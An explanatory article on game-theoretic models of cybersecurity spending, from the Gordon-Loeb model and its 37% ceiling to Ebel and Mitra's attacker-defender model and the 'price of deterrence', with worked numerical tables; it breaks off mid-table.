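# Attacker and defender investment in cybersecurity: how strategic attackers change defensive spending

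## Background: security spending when attacks are taken as given

The economics of cybersecurity investment is the study of how much an organisation should spend on protecting its computer systems and data. For example, a firm that holds a large customer database can buy more security each year, such as software that detects intruders, staff who install updates promptly, or a second set of backups. Each purchase makes a damaging break-in less likely, but the firm spends the money whether or not anybody attacks. Economists have built a fair number of models to find the point at which the firm should stop buying.

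The simplest models of security spending treat an attack much as an engineer treats a flood. The firm estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, then buys protection until another dollar of it would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar. In these *one-sided* models, only the defender makes a choice, and the threat is fixed.

A one-sided model takes attacks as given, which works for rivers because a river does not rise any higher when somebody raises the embankment. Criminals, however, can react to defences. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, can probe a firm's defences and then work harder, work less hard, or go elsewhere. If better defences make the gang give up, the firm gets more for its money than a one-sided model predicts. If the gang makes extra attempts for the same prize, the firm gets less. In a *two-sided* model,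 an attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest, taking the other's choice into account. The resulting security budget can be far from the one-sided budget for the same firm.

### Expected costs, best responses and games

Suppose a breach would cost the firm $10 million and has a probability of 0.75. The *expected loss* is the product, $7.5 million, which is the average across many firms in the same position, not the amount any one firm loses. If the firm spends $2 million on defence and this lowers the probability to 0.25, its expected loss falls to $2.5 million. Its *total expected cost*, which is the expected loss plus the defensive spending, is then $4.5 million. The firm should minimise this total, because if it considered only the expected loss, it would never stop spending.

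Working with averages this way makes sense for a risk-neutral firm, which is indifferent between a gamble and a certain payoff equal to the gamble's average. It makes much less sense if a single breach could destroy the firm, a case that most of the models below leave out.

When a second party also has a choice to make, the firm's best budget depends on what that party does. Game theorists call the best choice given the other party's choice a *best response*. Fedele and Roner (2020), in *Dangerous Games*, a review of the literature on security investment, illustrate the idea with two firms on a shared computer network, where part of what each firm spends also protects the other. Under their formula, if a breach costs 9 and half of each firm's spending spills over, a firm whose neighbour spends nothing should spend 2. If the neighbour spends 2, the best response drops to 1, because the neighbour's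 spending already gives the firm some protection. Both firms are at a best response when each spends 4/3.

That pair of budgets is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing only its own budget. A Nash equilibrium is the usual solution of a *simultaneous game*, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a *leader-follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before responding. The leader predicts the follower's response to each possible move and picks the move with the best result for itself after that response. In cybersecurity the leader is usually the defender, because its systems are already running when an attacker starts to scan them.

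### The Gordon-Loeb model

The one-sided literature starts with Gordon and Loeb (2002). *The Economics of Information Security Investment* considers a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, and one period in which to decide. An attack occurs with probability t and, if it occurs, succeeds with probability v, the *vulnerability*. A successful attack costs the firm λ.

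Gordon and Loeb then assume that the firm can spend money to reduce v but not t. They know that this is not always true. If every employee with access to the data counts as a threat, the firm can reduce the threat by restricting access. But keeping t fixed lets them combine the threat and the loss into L = tλ, where the attacker is represented only by the constant t. For simplicity, we assume from here on that an attack is certain (t = 1), so L is the cost of a breach and the vulnerability v is the probability of a breach.

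Write z for the firm's spending and S(z, v) for the vulnerability that remains after it. S is the *breach function*, and Gordon and Loeb impose a few conditions on it:

- An invulnerable asset stays invulnerable: S(z, 0) = 0.
- Without spending, the vulnerability stays where it was: S(0, v) = v.
- Spending always helps, but each further unit helps less than the one before. In calculus terms, the first derivative of S with respect to z is negative and the second is positive.
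- Enough spending brings the vulnerability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never quite to zero.

The third condition rules out a security product that does nothing until the firm has paid a large upfront fee. Gordon and Loeb defend it by treating z as an addition to the firm's existing measures. For example, an IT director who already spends some hours a week on security can always spend one more.

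The firm chooses z to make S(z, v)·L + z as small as possible. (If a unit of defensive effort costs d instead of 1, the second term becomes dz.) At the best budget z\*, the last unit of money saves exactly one unit of expected loss:

−S_z(z\*, v) · L = 1

where S_z is the derivative of S with respect to spending. If even the first unit of money would save less than it costs, the firm should spend nothing.

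To get an actual budget out of this, one needs an actual breach function. Gordon and Loeb work with two families:

- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

The parameters α and β measure how productive the spending is. In Class I, a given budget divides the vulnerability v by the same factor whatever its starting value. In Class II, spending raises v to a higher power, which cuts a low vulnerability by a large proportion but barely changes one close to 1. For example, squaring reduces a vulnerability of 0.30 to 0.09, but one of 0.97 only to 0.94.

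For Class I, the condition for the best budget has a tidy solution:

z\* = [(vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise.

### A worked budget

A firm with v = 0.75, L = 10, and α, β and d all equal to 1 has a remaining vulnerability of 0.75/(z + 1), and its best budget is √7.5 − 1, or about 1.74. Ebel and Mitra (2023) use the same values to illustrate their two-sided model in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, so this example will be useful again later.

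| Spending | Remaining vulnerability | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 1.74 | 0.27 | 2.74 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.88 | 4.88 |
| 6.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 7.50 |

At the best budget, the firm still has a more than one in four chance of a breach, and it should accept that risk. It could reduce the vulnerability to 0.10, but the spending required would leave it exactly as badly off as if it had done nothing.

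The total cost also changes little near the minimum. If the firm spends anywhere between 1 and 3, its total cost is at most about 9% above the minimum. This is reassuring because nobody knows α precisely, but it assumes that the attack stays the same when the budget changes.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a ceiling. For both of their classes, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss without spending, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms:

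z\* ≤ vL/e ≈ 0.37 · vL

The firm in the example spends 1.74, or 23% of its expected loss of 7.5. For Class I with β = 1, this share cannot exceed 25%. The limit is about 30% for β = 2 and rises towards 37% as β grows.

The 37% is a maximum, and the best budget is often well below it. It is also a percentage of the *expected* loss. Gordon and Loeb remark that security vendors will naturally talk about the potential loss, which is typically ten times larger. Fixed costs raise the maximum. A firm that must pay an amount F before any protection works can sensibly spend a further F/(vL) of its expected loss, provided that protection is still worth buying.

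Gordon and Loeb proved the rule only for Class I and Class II, and left open whether it holds for every breach function that meets their conditions. The rule fails for some of these functions, but it holds for a much larger group than the two classes. Baryshnikov (2012) and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, independently proved that it holds whenever the breach function is *log-convex* in spending, meaning that the logarithm of S is a convex function of z. Each further unit of money then removes no larger a percentage of the remaining vulnerability than the previous unit did. This is a stronger condition than ordinary diminishing returns, which only require the reductions to shrink in percentage points.

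Lelarge's proof is short enough to give here. Let M be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z\*. At that budget, one more unit of money reduces the expected loss by one unit, which is a fraction 1/M of what is left. By log-convexity, every earlier unit of money removed at least that fraction. So if we run the spending backwards from z\* to zero, the expected loss must grow at a compound rate of at least 1/M, and we get

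vL ≥ M · e^(z\*/M)

With u = z\*/M, rearranging gives z\*/(vL) ≤ u · e^(−u). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at u = 1, so a firm can be at the ceiling only if it spends as much on defence as it still expects to lose.

Lelarge also argues that a real breach function could be log-convex. Suppose a firm can buy a number of independent protections, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Each protection then multiplies the probability of a breach by some factor below 1. A sensible firm first buys the protection that gives the largest percentage reduction for its price, so further spending brings smaller percentage reductions. (Lelarge lets the firm buy a fraction of a protection, so the breach probability falls continuously with spending.) The argument depends on the protections being independent, and the effects of two products that are both useless against a stolen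 password do not multiply in this way.

### Why the most exposed assets may get nothing

One might expect the most vulnerable assets to deserve the most money. Under Class I they do. Under Class II the best budget rises with vulnerability for a while, then falls, and then drops to zero. Here are the budgets for a firm with L = 10 and α = 1 (and β = 1 in Class I):

| Initial vulnerability | Expected loss without spending | Best budget, Class I | Best budget, Class II |
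| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.24 | 1.79 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.74 | 2.67 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 2.08 | 0 |

With a vulnerability of 0.90 and a Class II breach function, the firm expects to lose 9 but should still spend nothing, because the first unit of spending would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.95, and later units would reduce it by less. In Gordon and Loeb's own illustration, with α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, protection is worth buying only when the vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7.

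Their example of such an asset is the news that a company wants to sell one of its divisions. Employees, bankers and potential buyers all know, and the story can get out in so many ways that closing off a few of them achieves almost nothing. An unpatched server may be just as vulnerable, but one cheap update fixes most of the problem, so Class I seems to describe it better. Lelarge gives a general condition that separates the two cases. The best budget never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra unit of money reduces the probability of a breach at least as much for a more vulnerable asset as for a less vulnerable one. Class II violates this condition when v is close to 1.

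So a high vulnerability is not in itself a reason to spend. What matters is how much the next unit of money changes it.

### Breach functions that break the ceiling

In 2006 Kjell Hausken tested breach functions with other shapes. As Fedele and Roner recount, he let the returns to spending stay constant, increase, or increase at first and diminish later, and found that the 37% ceiling no longer held. A monitoring system can have returns of the last kind. If it covers a tenth of the network, it catches very little, because an intruder can use the rest. Its value comes when coverage is nearly complete. As the stakes rise, a firm facing such returns spends nothing until the whole programme is worth buying, then buys most of it at once.

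*On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that the rule can fail even under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, including the assumption of diminishing returns that Hausken had dropped. It used the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending an amount b removes the threat completely. Returns diminish in the ordinary sense when k is above 1, but the function is not log-convex, because each unit of money removes a larger percentage of the remaining vulnerability as spending approaches b.

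In the limiting case k = 2, a firm with an expected loss of 7.5 that can buy complete protection for 7.5 does best to spend 3.75, or 50% of the expected loss. Willemson proved that the best budget can come arbitrarily close to 50% without breaking any of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. He did this by replacing the part of the curve beyond the best budget with a tail that never reaches zero. When he also dropped the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, which has no obvious economic meaning, he found examples where the best budget is close to 100% of the expected loss.

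I don't think this makes the 37% ceiling useless, but it is a theorem about a certain family of curves. Whether a given firm faces such a curve is an empirical question, and Willemson fairly points out that nobody had shown that either of Gordon and Loeb's classes matches a real case. The weaker assumption of diminishing returns has a little support from work by Tanaka and colleagues on 3,241 local e-government systems in Japan, which Fedele and Roner cite. But Willemson's example shows that diminishing returns alone do not imply the ceiling.

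### Lasting assets and clustered attacks

The original model covers a single period and gives security no value after it ends. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) treats security as an asset, a stock of software, equipment and trained staff. Each year the stock loses a fraction δ of its value, and the money tied up in it could have earned a return r elsewhere. Holding one unit of security for a year therefore costs r + δ, compared with 1 in the original model. The firm should build up its stock until the last unit reduces expected annual loss by r + δ.

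Krutilla and colleagues use typical discount rates and replacement cycles to put r + δ between 0.13 and 0.53, though they call these bounds illustrative. At 0.30, the best stock of security for the firm in the worked example is 4, which costs 1.2 a year to hold. The firm's vulnerability falls to 0.15, and its total expected cost is 2.7 a year, compared with 4.48 in the single-period version. The firm is much better protected than in that version and spends less on security each year.

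The 37% ceiling still applies in this setting, but only to the yearly cost of holding the stock. The stock itself can be worth up to 0.37/(r + δ) times a year's expected loss, a limit that falls between 0.70 and 2.84 times that loss for the range above. A manager who compares a security system's purchase price with one year's expected loss could easily think the firm is overspending when it is not. In the main numerical example of Krutilla and colleagues, the best stock prevents between 59% and 84% of the expected loss, compared with 37% in the single-period model.

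The threat, however, is still fixed, as it was in 2002. Krutilla and colleagues assume that the organisation is under attack at every moment. They do not use game theory because, they argue, the attackers are an amorphous, unidentified group who do not face reprisals. This is a good reason to ignore retaliation but a weaker reason to ignore the attackers' choices, since an anonymous criminal can still decide that a well-defended firm is not worth attacking.

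*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further by letting the rate of attacks change over time. Real attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. The paper models this with a Hawkes process, a random process in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. In one simulation, the attack rate has a base level of 27 per unit of time, every attack adds 9 to it, and the excess then decays at a rate of 15. The paper's formulas give a long-run average rate of 67.5, which means that earlier attacks trigger around 60% of all attacks.

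A firm in this model observes attacks as they arrive and continuously adjusts its investment. It invests more after a burst begins, because more attacks will probably follow. Its protection wears out over time, as in the work of Krutilla and colleagues. Adjusting investment this way does significantly better than a fixed budget, and also better than a policy designed for attacks that arrive independently.

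This model is still one-sided, because attackers do not respond to the firm even though the firm responds to them. The rate of attacks depends only on when earlier attacks took place. Callegaro and colleagues note that whether those attacks succeeded does not matter to the firm's decision, because success does not affect later attacks. A firm that triples its defences faces attacks at the same rate as before, but more of them fail.

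### Where the two-sided model came from

Two-sided models are older than computer security. Ebel and Mitra trace theirs to the RAND Corporation, the American military research institute, where the problem first came up around 1951. The mathematician John Danskin later worked out the theory. His 1967 book, *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, deals with weapons such as the Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris. A country cannot hide systems that large, so it has to assume that its opponent will see how much it has put into each and then choose the most damaging mix of anti-missile and anti-submarine effort.

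In a 1966 paper, Danskin gave the example of defences built "in concrete" long before a battle, while the attacker plans with full knowledge of them. He remarked that such problems "are not games in the usual sense", since one side always moves second and sees everything. In today's terms, they are leader-follower games in which the follower wants the worst outcome for the leader, so the leader picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Commercial security differs from this military problem because a criminal usually cares only about how much there is to gain, which can be very different from how much the victim loses.

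In 1993 Jajodia and Millen described computer security as a kind of game between the designer of a system and a potential attacker. Gordon and Loeb quoted them, and acknowledged in their conclusion that their own model leaves out how attackers change strategy in response to new security. Others soon began to model attackers' choices. Hausken (2006), in a separate paper from the one on breach functions, let an attacker decide how to spread an attack over several firms, and Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) compared a firm that treats hackers as a fixed risk with one that treats them as opponents.

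Ebel and Mitra's 2023 paper combines the two lines of work most directly. They simplify the RAND problem to one type of attack, in which every attempt has the same chance of success, and take their breach functions from Gordon and Loeb. The defender spends first. The attacker then sees how vulnerable the system still is and decides how many attempts are worth making.

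## How much effort a profit-seeking attacker puts in

In the model by Ebel and Mitra, the attacker makes y attempts on a system with vulnerability s. Each attempt costs c, and a breach earns G. The attempts are independent, like throws of the same die, so the chance that all y of them fail is (1 − s)^y. The breach probability is therefore

T(s, y) = 1 − (1 − s)^y

If s = 0.75, the attacker gets in with probability 0.75 after one attempt, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. Each extra attempt raises this probability by less than the one before but costs the same. The attacker chooses y to maximize its expected profit, G·T − c·y.

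### Where the attacker stops

The algebra is easier with h = −ln(1 − s), which is close to s for a well-protected system and larger for a weak one (0.105 at s = 0.10, but 1.39 at s = 0.75). The breach probability becomes 1 − e^(−hy), and expected profit is highest when

G · h · e^(−hy) = c

The left-hand side is what a little more effort earns. It is the prize, times the rate at which effort produces a break-in, times the chance that nothing has worked so far. Solving for y gives the attacker's best response, and putting that back into T gives the breach probability that results:

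- y\*(s) = ln(Gh/c) / h
- T\*(s) = 1 − c/(Gh) = 1 − 1/[(G/c)(−ln(1 − s))]

Both formulas hold only if Gh is greater than c. Otherwise even the first bit of effort costs more than it brings in, and the attacker stays away. The vulnerability at which this happens is

s_P = 1 − e^(−c/G)

Only the ratio G/c matters here. It is also the most attempts that could make sense, because that many attempts cost as much as the prize. When G/c is large, s_P is roughly c/G. For example, s_P is 0.095 when G = 10 and c = 1.

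The model allows fractions of an attempt, which is reasonable if y stands for effort in general. If the attacker can only make whole attempts, the first one is profitable when sG > c, so the threshold for s is exactly c/G, or 0.10 in the example.

### Why better defence can attract more effort

Here is the attacker's response to the firm from the worked budget earlier, with v = 0.75, a Class I breach function, and α and β equal to 1:

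| Added defence z | Vulnerability s | Attempts y\* | Breach probability T\* | Attacker's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.93 | 7.38 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 0.79 | 4.58 |
| 2.15 | 0.24 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.99 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 6.88 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no added defence, the attacker makes about 1.9 attempts. It stops there because it already has a 93% chance of success and more attempts would add little. If the firm spends 1 on defence, the same 1.9 attempts would give the attacker only a 59% chance of success. More attempts are then worthwhile, so the attacker makes 3.3.

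Further defensive spending eventually reduces the attacker's effort. At z = 4, the first attempt brings in 1.5 on average and costs 1, but after three failures a fourth attempt is not worth planning for. The attacker works hardest on targets of intermediate difficulty, because easy targets need few attempts and hard ones make only a few worthwhile.

The peak is at s₊ = 1 − e^(−ec/G), where the attacker's effort is

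y₊ = G/(ec)

or about 37% of the effort that the prize could justify. In the example, this is 3.68 attempts at z = 2.15. (A figure caption in an earlier version of the paper, Ebel and Mitra (2022), *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, gives 6.88 for the position of the peak, but that is the point where attacks stop.) The breach probability at the peak is always 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whatever G and c are. So extra defence provokes extra effort as long as the attacker succeeds more than 63% of the time. A firm whose vulnerability starts below s₊, which is 0.24 here, never sees the rise at all.

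An attacker can make more attempts without causing more breaches. T\* and the attacker's profit both fall with each row of the table, even where attempts increase.

Ebel and Mitra compare the rising part of the curve to an arms race, and find it "tempting to conjecture" that the whole curve mirrors the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The analogy is fairly loose. In their model each side moves once, so nothing escalates over time, and the curve compares alternative budgets for the same firm. The attacker also stops because the next attempt is a bad investment, not because it runs out of money, whereas the Cold War account they quote describes an arms race crippling the Soviet economy.

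### Paying up front, and learning from failure

The falling part of the curve depends on the assumption that the attacker pays for all y attempts even if the first one succeeds. If it instead pays for attempts one at a time and stops once one succeeds, a failed attempt doesn't change the odds, prize or cost of the next. So if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too, and the attacker continues until it succeeds.

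The threshold hardly moves, because an attempt is still profitable only if s is above c/G. But when s is above c/G, the attacker is now certain to get in eventually, so adding defence without reaching the threshold makes the breach more expensive for the attacker but no less likely. The attacker's average number of attempts is 1/s, which rises from 1.3 with no added defence to 10 just before the threshold. Beyond the threshold, the attacker makes no attempts.

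Which version is more accurate depends on the attack. A criminal who sends a million phishing emails at once has made the whole investment before anyone clicks, whereas an intruder working by hand can stop at any point.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, also explicitly assume that the attacker pays up front. Their attacker searches for a way past an AI system's safeguards while the defender searches for the same weakness to repair it. As the defender's search gets faster, attack effort can again rise before it falls. If the speed of repair after a break-in is held constant, effort in their formulas peaks at 25% of what the prize could justify, and the attacker succeeds half the time at that peak. The rise and fall therefore does not depend on Ebel and Mitra's formula for T, but both models assume payment in advance.

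Independence is a separate assumption, and it fails for password guessing. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, consider an attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses against it. The attacker tries the most common passwords first, so the first guess is much more likely to succeed than the thousandth. Each guess costs money, and the attacker gives up when the next one costs more than it is likely to earn. To keep such an attacker away altogether, a defender has to make even the best attempt unprofitable, which takes more than making an average one unprofitable.

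Each failed guess also rules out one candidate and makes the others a little more likely, which can keep the attacker guessing for a very long time. Blocki and colleagues show that if password popularity follows Zipf's law, with a few very common passwords and a long tail of rarer ones, the attacker never gives up once the ratio of prize to guessing cost exceeds a finite threshold. They estimate that the ratio was almost certainly above this threshold for the passwords stolen from Yahoo!, Dropbox, LastPass and AshleyMadison. They recommend raising c without changing s, by storing passwords with functions that need a lot of memory and so make every guess expensive.

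Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. In Danskin's weapons model, the chance that any one weapon gets through rises with the number of weapons, because a large salvo can swamp the defence. Something similar may happen when alerts overwhelm a security team. Fifty simultaneous attempts might then be profitable even if a single attempt is not, so the defender would need to reduce vulnerability below s_P to deter the attacker.

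### The price of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra call the defensive effort that brings vulnerability down to s_P the *price of deterrence*, written z_P. (In money it is d·z_P.) For a Class I breach function,

z_P = [(v/s_P)^(1/β) − 1] / α

The attacker's ratio G/c determines how low the vulnerability has to be, and v determines how far the firm has to go to get there. Two firms that face the same criminal with the same prize can therefore face very different prices. The table gives the price for both of Gordon and Loeb's classes, with α and β equal to 1:

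| Initial vulnerability v | Class I, G/c = 10 | Class I, G/c = 20 | Class II, G/c = 10 | Class II, G/c = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 4.13 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 0.50 | 4.25 | 9.25 | 2.39 | 3.36 |
| 0.75 | 6.88 | 14.38 | 7.18 | 9.50 |
| 0.95 | 8.98 | 18.48 | 44.86 | 57.89 |

Doubling the prize slightly more than doubles the price under Class I, but raises it by only about a third under Class II for the firm in the example. A firm that starts out very exposed fares very badly under Class II, though, because spending barely reduces a vulnerability close to 1.

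The defender's loss L does not appear in the formula, so deterring a breach that would ruin the firm costs no more than deterring one that would only embarrass it, provided the attacker earns the same from both. L matters only when the defender decides whether deterrence is worth the cost.

### What the attacker has to know and pay

Deterrence works only if the attacker knows about the defence. Ebel and Mitra assume that the attacker knows s, perhaps from scanning the system. Suppose the firm in the example spends the full 6.88 but the attacker believes the vulnerability is still 0.75. The attacker would make its 1.9 attempts anyway and get in with probability 0.17, so the spending would protect the firm well without deterring the attack. The threshold applies to the vulnerability the attacker *expects*, so a firm with strong defences has a reason to let attackers know about them, as Cremonini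 and Nizovtsev (2009) argue in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*.

Attackers with fixed costs are cheaper to deter. Ebel and Mitra expect real attackers to have large fixed costs, but leave them out. Suppose the attacker in the example has to pay 1 for a tool before it can make any attempts. It then needs a profit of at least 1 from the attempts themselves, so it stops attacking at z = 3.79 instead of 6.88. At that point its effort drops straight from 3.1 attempts to none instead of tapering off.

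Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, used two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec to study how quickly mass attackers switch to new weaknesses. For about 800 days after a first attack, a computer was more likely to face another attack on the same weakness than an attack on a new one. Allodi and colleagues attribute this delay to the large initial cost of developing a new exploit, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. Reusing an exploit that already works costs very little.

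Because attackers can reuse an exploit cheaply, a fixed cost may also protect any single firm less than the calculation above suggests. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who finds an unreported flaw in a product that many organisations use. The thief can rob one victim after another until somebody notices the flaw and the manufacturer repairs it. If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the exploit lasts for ten thefts on average and is worth ten times the profit from one. If the attacker in the example can spread its fixed cost of 1 over ten similar victims, the amount each must spend to deter it goes back up to 5.85.

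Schechter and Smith also subtract an expected punishment from the thief's profit. In Ebel and Mitra's model, this would work much like a higher cost per attempt, c. For example, a 5% chance of a penalty of 20 would raise c from 1 to 2 and reduce the price of deterrence from 6.88 to 3.14. Few firms can arrange this themselves, because catching criminals abroad is a job for governments.

Another assumption is that every attempt costs the same. An attacker's costs might instead rise as easy methods run out or as the attacker has to rent more computers. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026), which also treats attack attempts as independent, allows for such rising costs and gives extra graphics processors as an example. If the first unit of effort still costs c, rising costs reduce the amount of effort but do not change the threshold s_P, which depends only on whether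 the first unit is profitable.

If the first unit of effort costs almost nothing, however, defence can't deter the attacker completely. The attacker in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) chooses a route through a telecommunications network and how much effort to put in. One of the paper's cost functions is quadratic, which makes the cost of a very small effort negligible. Better defence then reduces the attacker's effort, but a little effort is always profitable as long as a breach is possible. This seems a fair description of automated scanning, which costs so little that no realistic defence budget would stop it.

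The price also depends on the attacker's attitude to risk. A risk-averse attacker needs better odds before it will attack, which raises s_P and lowers the price. A risk-seeking attacker is harder to deter. If it treats a chance of winning 10 as a risk-neutral attacker would treat the same chance of winning 20, the price for the firm in the example is 14.38.

Most firms face more than one attacker. If all of them have the same G/c, the threshold doesn't change, because an attempt that is unprofitable for one is unprofitable for all. Above the threshold, more attackers make a breach more likely. At z = 2.15, a single attacker succeeds 63% of the time, but if two attackers act independently and each can sell its own copy of the data, the probability that at least one succeeds is 86%. If G/c varies among attackers, the firm has to spend enough to deter the one with the highest G/c.

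## How the defender's best budget changes

The defender in the model by Ebel and Mitra moves first, but it knows how the attacker will respond. It can therefore work out the breach probability T\* that follows from any level of vulnerability and choose its budget accordingly. Write Z(s, v) for the defensive effort that brings vulnerability down from v to s. The defender's total expected cost is

L · T\*(s) + d · Z(s, v)

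and it chooses the s, no higher than v, that makes this total smallest. A one-sided firm solves the same problem with s in place of T\*(s).

The firm in the worked example (v = 0.75, L = G = 10, everything else equal to 1) has a total expected cost of 9.28 if it spends nothing. The total falls to 8.61 at the one-sided budget of 1.74 and to 7.85 at a budget of 4. It is lowest, at 6.88, when the firm spends 6.88, nearly four times the one-sided budget. That is just enough to deter all attacks, so the firm has no expected loss and any further spending would be wasted.

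In the one-sided version, each unit of spending lowered the breach probability by less than the one before, so the firm stopped early. Here every unit lowers it by 13 or 14 percentage points. Each unit costs 1 and saves at least 1.33, so all of them are worth buying.

### Why small steps can mislead

Returns to spending don't diminish, because the attacker's response has the form T\* = 1 − (c/G)/h. For a well-protected system, 1/h is close to 1/s − 1/2, where 1/s is the average number of attempts a break-in takes. The breach probability therefore falls roughly linearly as that number rises. With a Class I breach function and β = 1, each unit of defence adds the same amount to 1/s. With Class II, each unit multiplies 1/s by the same factor, so the last units of defence lower the breach probability far more than the first.

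Ebel and Mitra have a Class II example with L = G = $100,000, c = $10,000, d = $1 and α = 0.0001. Here are the costs for a firm with an initial vulnerability of 0.79:

| Spending | Vulnerability | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0.79 | $93,600 | $93,600 |
| $10,000 | 0.62 | $89,800 | $99,800 |
| $26,400 | 0.42 | $81,900 | $108,300 |
| $50,000 | 0.24 | $64,100 | $114,100 |
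| $70,000 | 0.15 | $39,200 | $109,200 |
| $80,000 | 0.12 | $21,700 | $101,700 |
| $89,800 | 0.095 | $0 | $89,800 |

The first $10,000 saves only $3,800. If the firm stopped there because of the poor return, it would miss the best budget, which is nine times larger. The total cost rises until the firm has spent about $51,000, then starts to fall.

The one-sided budget in the third row nearly halves the vulnerability, but the attacker responds by raising its effort from 1.8 to 3.1 attempts. The breach probability therefore falls only from 0.94 to 0.82, and the firm would have been better off spending nothing.

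Ebel and Mitra also explain the hump by noting that attackers can put more effort into attacking a very exposed firm when it improves its security a little. They write that the defender's expected loss may then increase. In their model, the sum of expected loss and defensive spending may increase, but the expected loss alone does not.

The cost curve can also dip before the hump. At very high vulnerabilities, 1/h changes quickly, so a little defence can be worth buying even if slightly more isn't. Ebel and Mitra illustrate this with a Class I function with v = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 1.2. If L = 3, G = 5 and both unit costs are 1, which matches the loss-to-gain ratio in their illustration, the total cost starts at 2.739 and dips to 2.730 at a budget of 0.11. It then climbs to 2.82 at a budget of 1.95 and falls to 2.80 at the price of deterrence. The best budget is 0.11, but it saves the firm only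 about 0.3%.

### All in, some or none

A curve with at most one dip and one hump leaves three candidates for the best budget, which Ebel and Mitra call "all in", "some" and "none". A firm that goes "all in" spends enough to deter attacks. A firm that chooses "some" spends the amount at the bottom of the dip, where attacks continue, and a firm that chooses "none" spends nothing.

Which one is best depends largely on the *loss-to-gain ratio*

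R = (L/d) / (G/c)

R is the most defensive effort that the loss could justify, divided by the most attempts that the prize could justify. It is high if a breach is expensive for the defender, defence is cheap, the prize is small or attacks are expensive.

To see how R enters, compare what the next dollar costs with what it saves. For Class II, another dollar of defence pays for itself if

αR · ln(1/v) > (1 − s)h²/s

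The left-hand side does not change as the firm spends more. The right-hand side is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and peaks at about 0.65 near s = 0.8. The saving per dollar is the left-hand side divided by the right-hand side. For the firm in the table, where αR = 1, the first dollar saves 36 cents and the last dollar before deterrence saves $2.48.

If the left-hand side is above 0.65, every dollar up to the price of deterrence pays for itself. This happens when v is below a critical value

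v̂ = e^(−0.65/(αR))

which is 0.52 in the dollar example. Class I has a critical value of its own, and with β = 1 it is simply αR. For either class, the best decision is then as follows:

- If v is below v̂, the firm should go all in.
- If v is above v̂ and the firm can't reach a dip by reducing its vulnerability, it should go all in or spend nothing. It goes all in if the price of deterrence is less than L · T\*(v), the expected loss without spending.
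- If v is above v̂ and there is a dip within reach, the firm should go all in or stop at the dip, whichever has the lower total cost.

For Class II functions with αR below about 2.87, the dip is always out of reach, so "some" is never the answer.

In the worked example, αR = 1 and v = 0.75, so the firm should invest heavily, and its best budget is 6.88. If its potential loss were 7 instead of 10, R would be 0.7 and the best budget would fall to 0.25. The one-sided budget would fall much less, from 1.74 to 1.29.

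The price of deterrence doesn't depend on L, however, so the firm should spend 6.88 whether a breach costs it 10 or 100. The one-sided budget grows with the square root of L and exceeds the two-sided budget once L passes about 83. The one-sided budget is therefore too high for a firm with a great deal to lose but little worth stealing.

Spending some money, but not enough to deter the attacker, matters more if the cost of reducing vulnerability rises very quickly. Gordon and Loeb required β to be at least 1 in Class I, but Ebel and Mitra also allow smaller values. With β = 0.5, the firm has to quadruple z + 1 to halve its vulnerability. In the worked example with this β and a loss of 50, deterrence would cost 61.1, more than the entire loss. Spending nothing leaves an expected loss of 46.4, while the best budget of 10.2 brings the total cost down to 40.5. The one-sided budget is 6.1, so the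 strategic attacker raises the firm's spending even though the firm doesn't try to deter it.

### One-sided and two-sided budgets compared

For the Class II dollar example, the budgets are:

| Initial vulnerability | One-sided budget | Price of deterrence | Expected loss without spending, two-sided | Two-sided budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | $2,800 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
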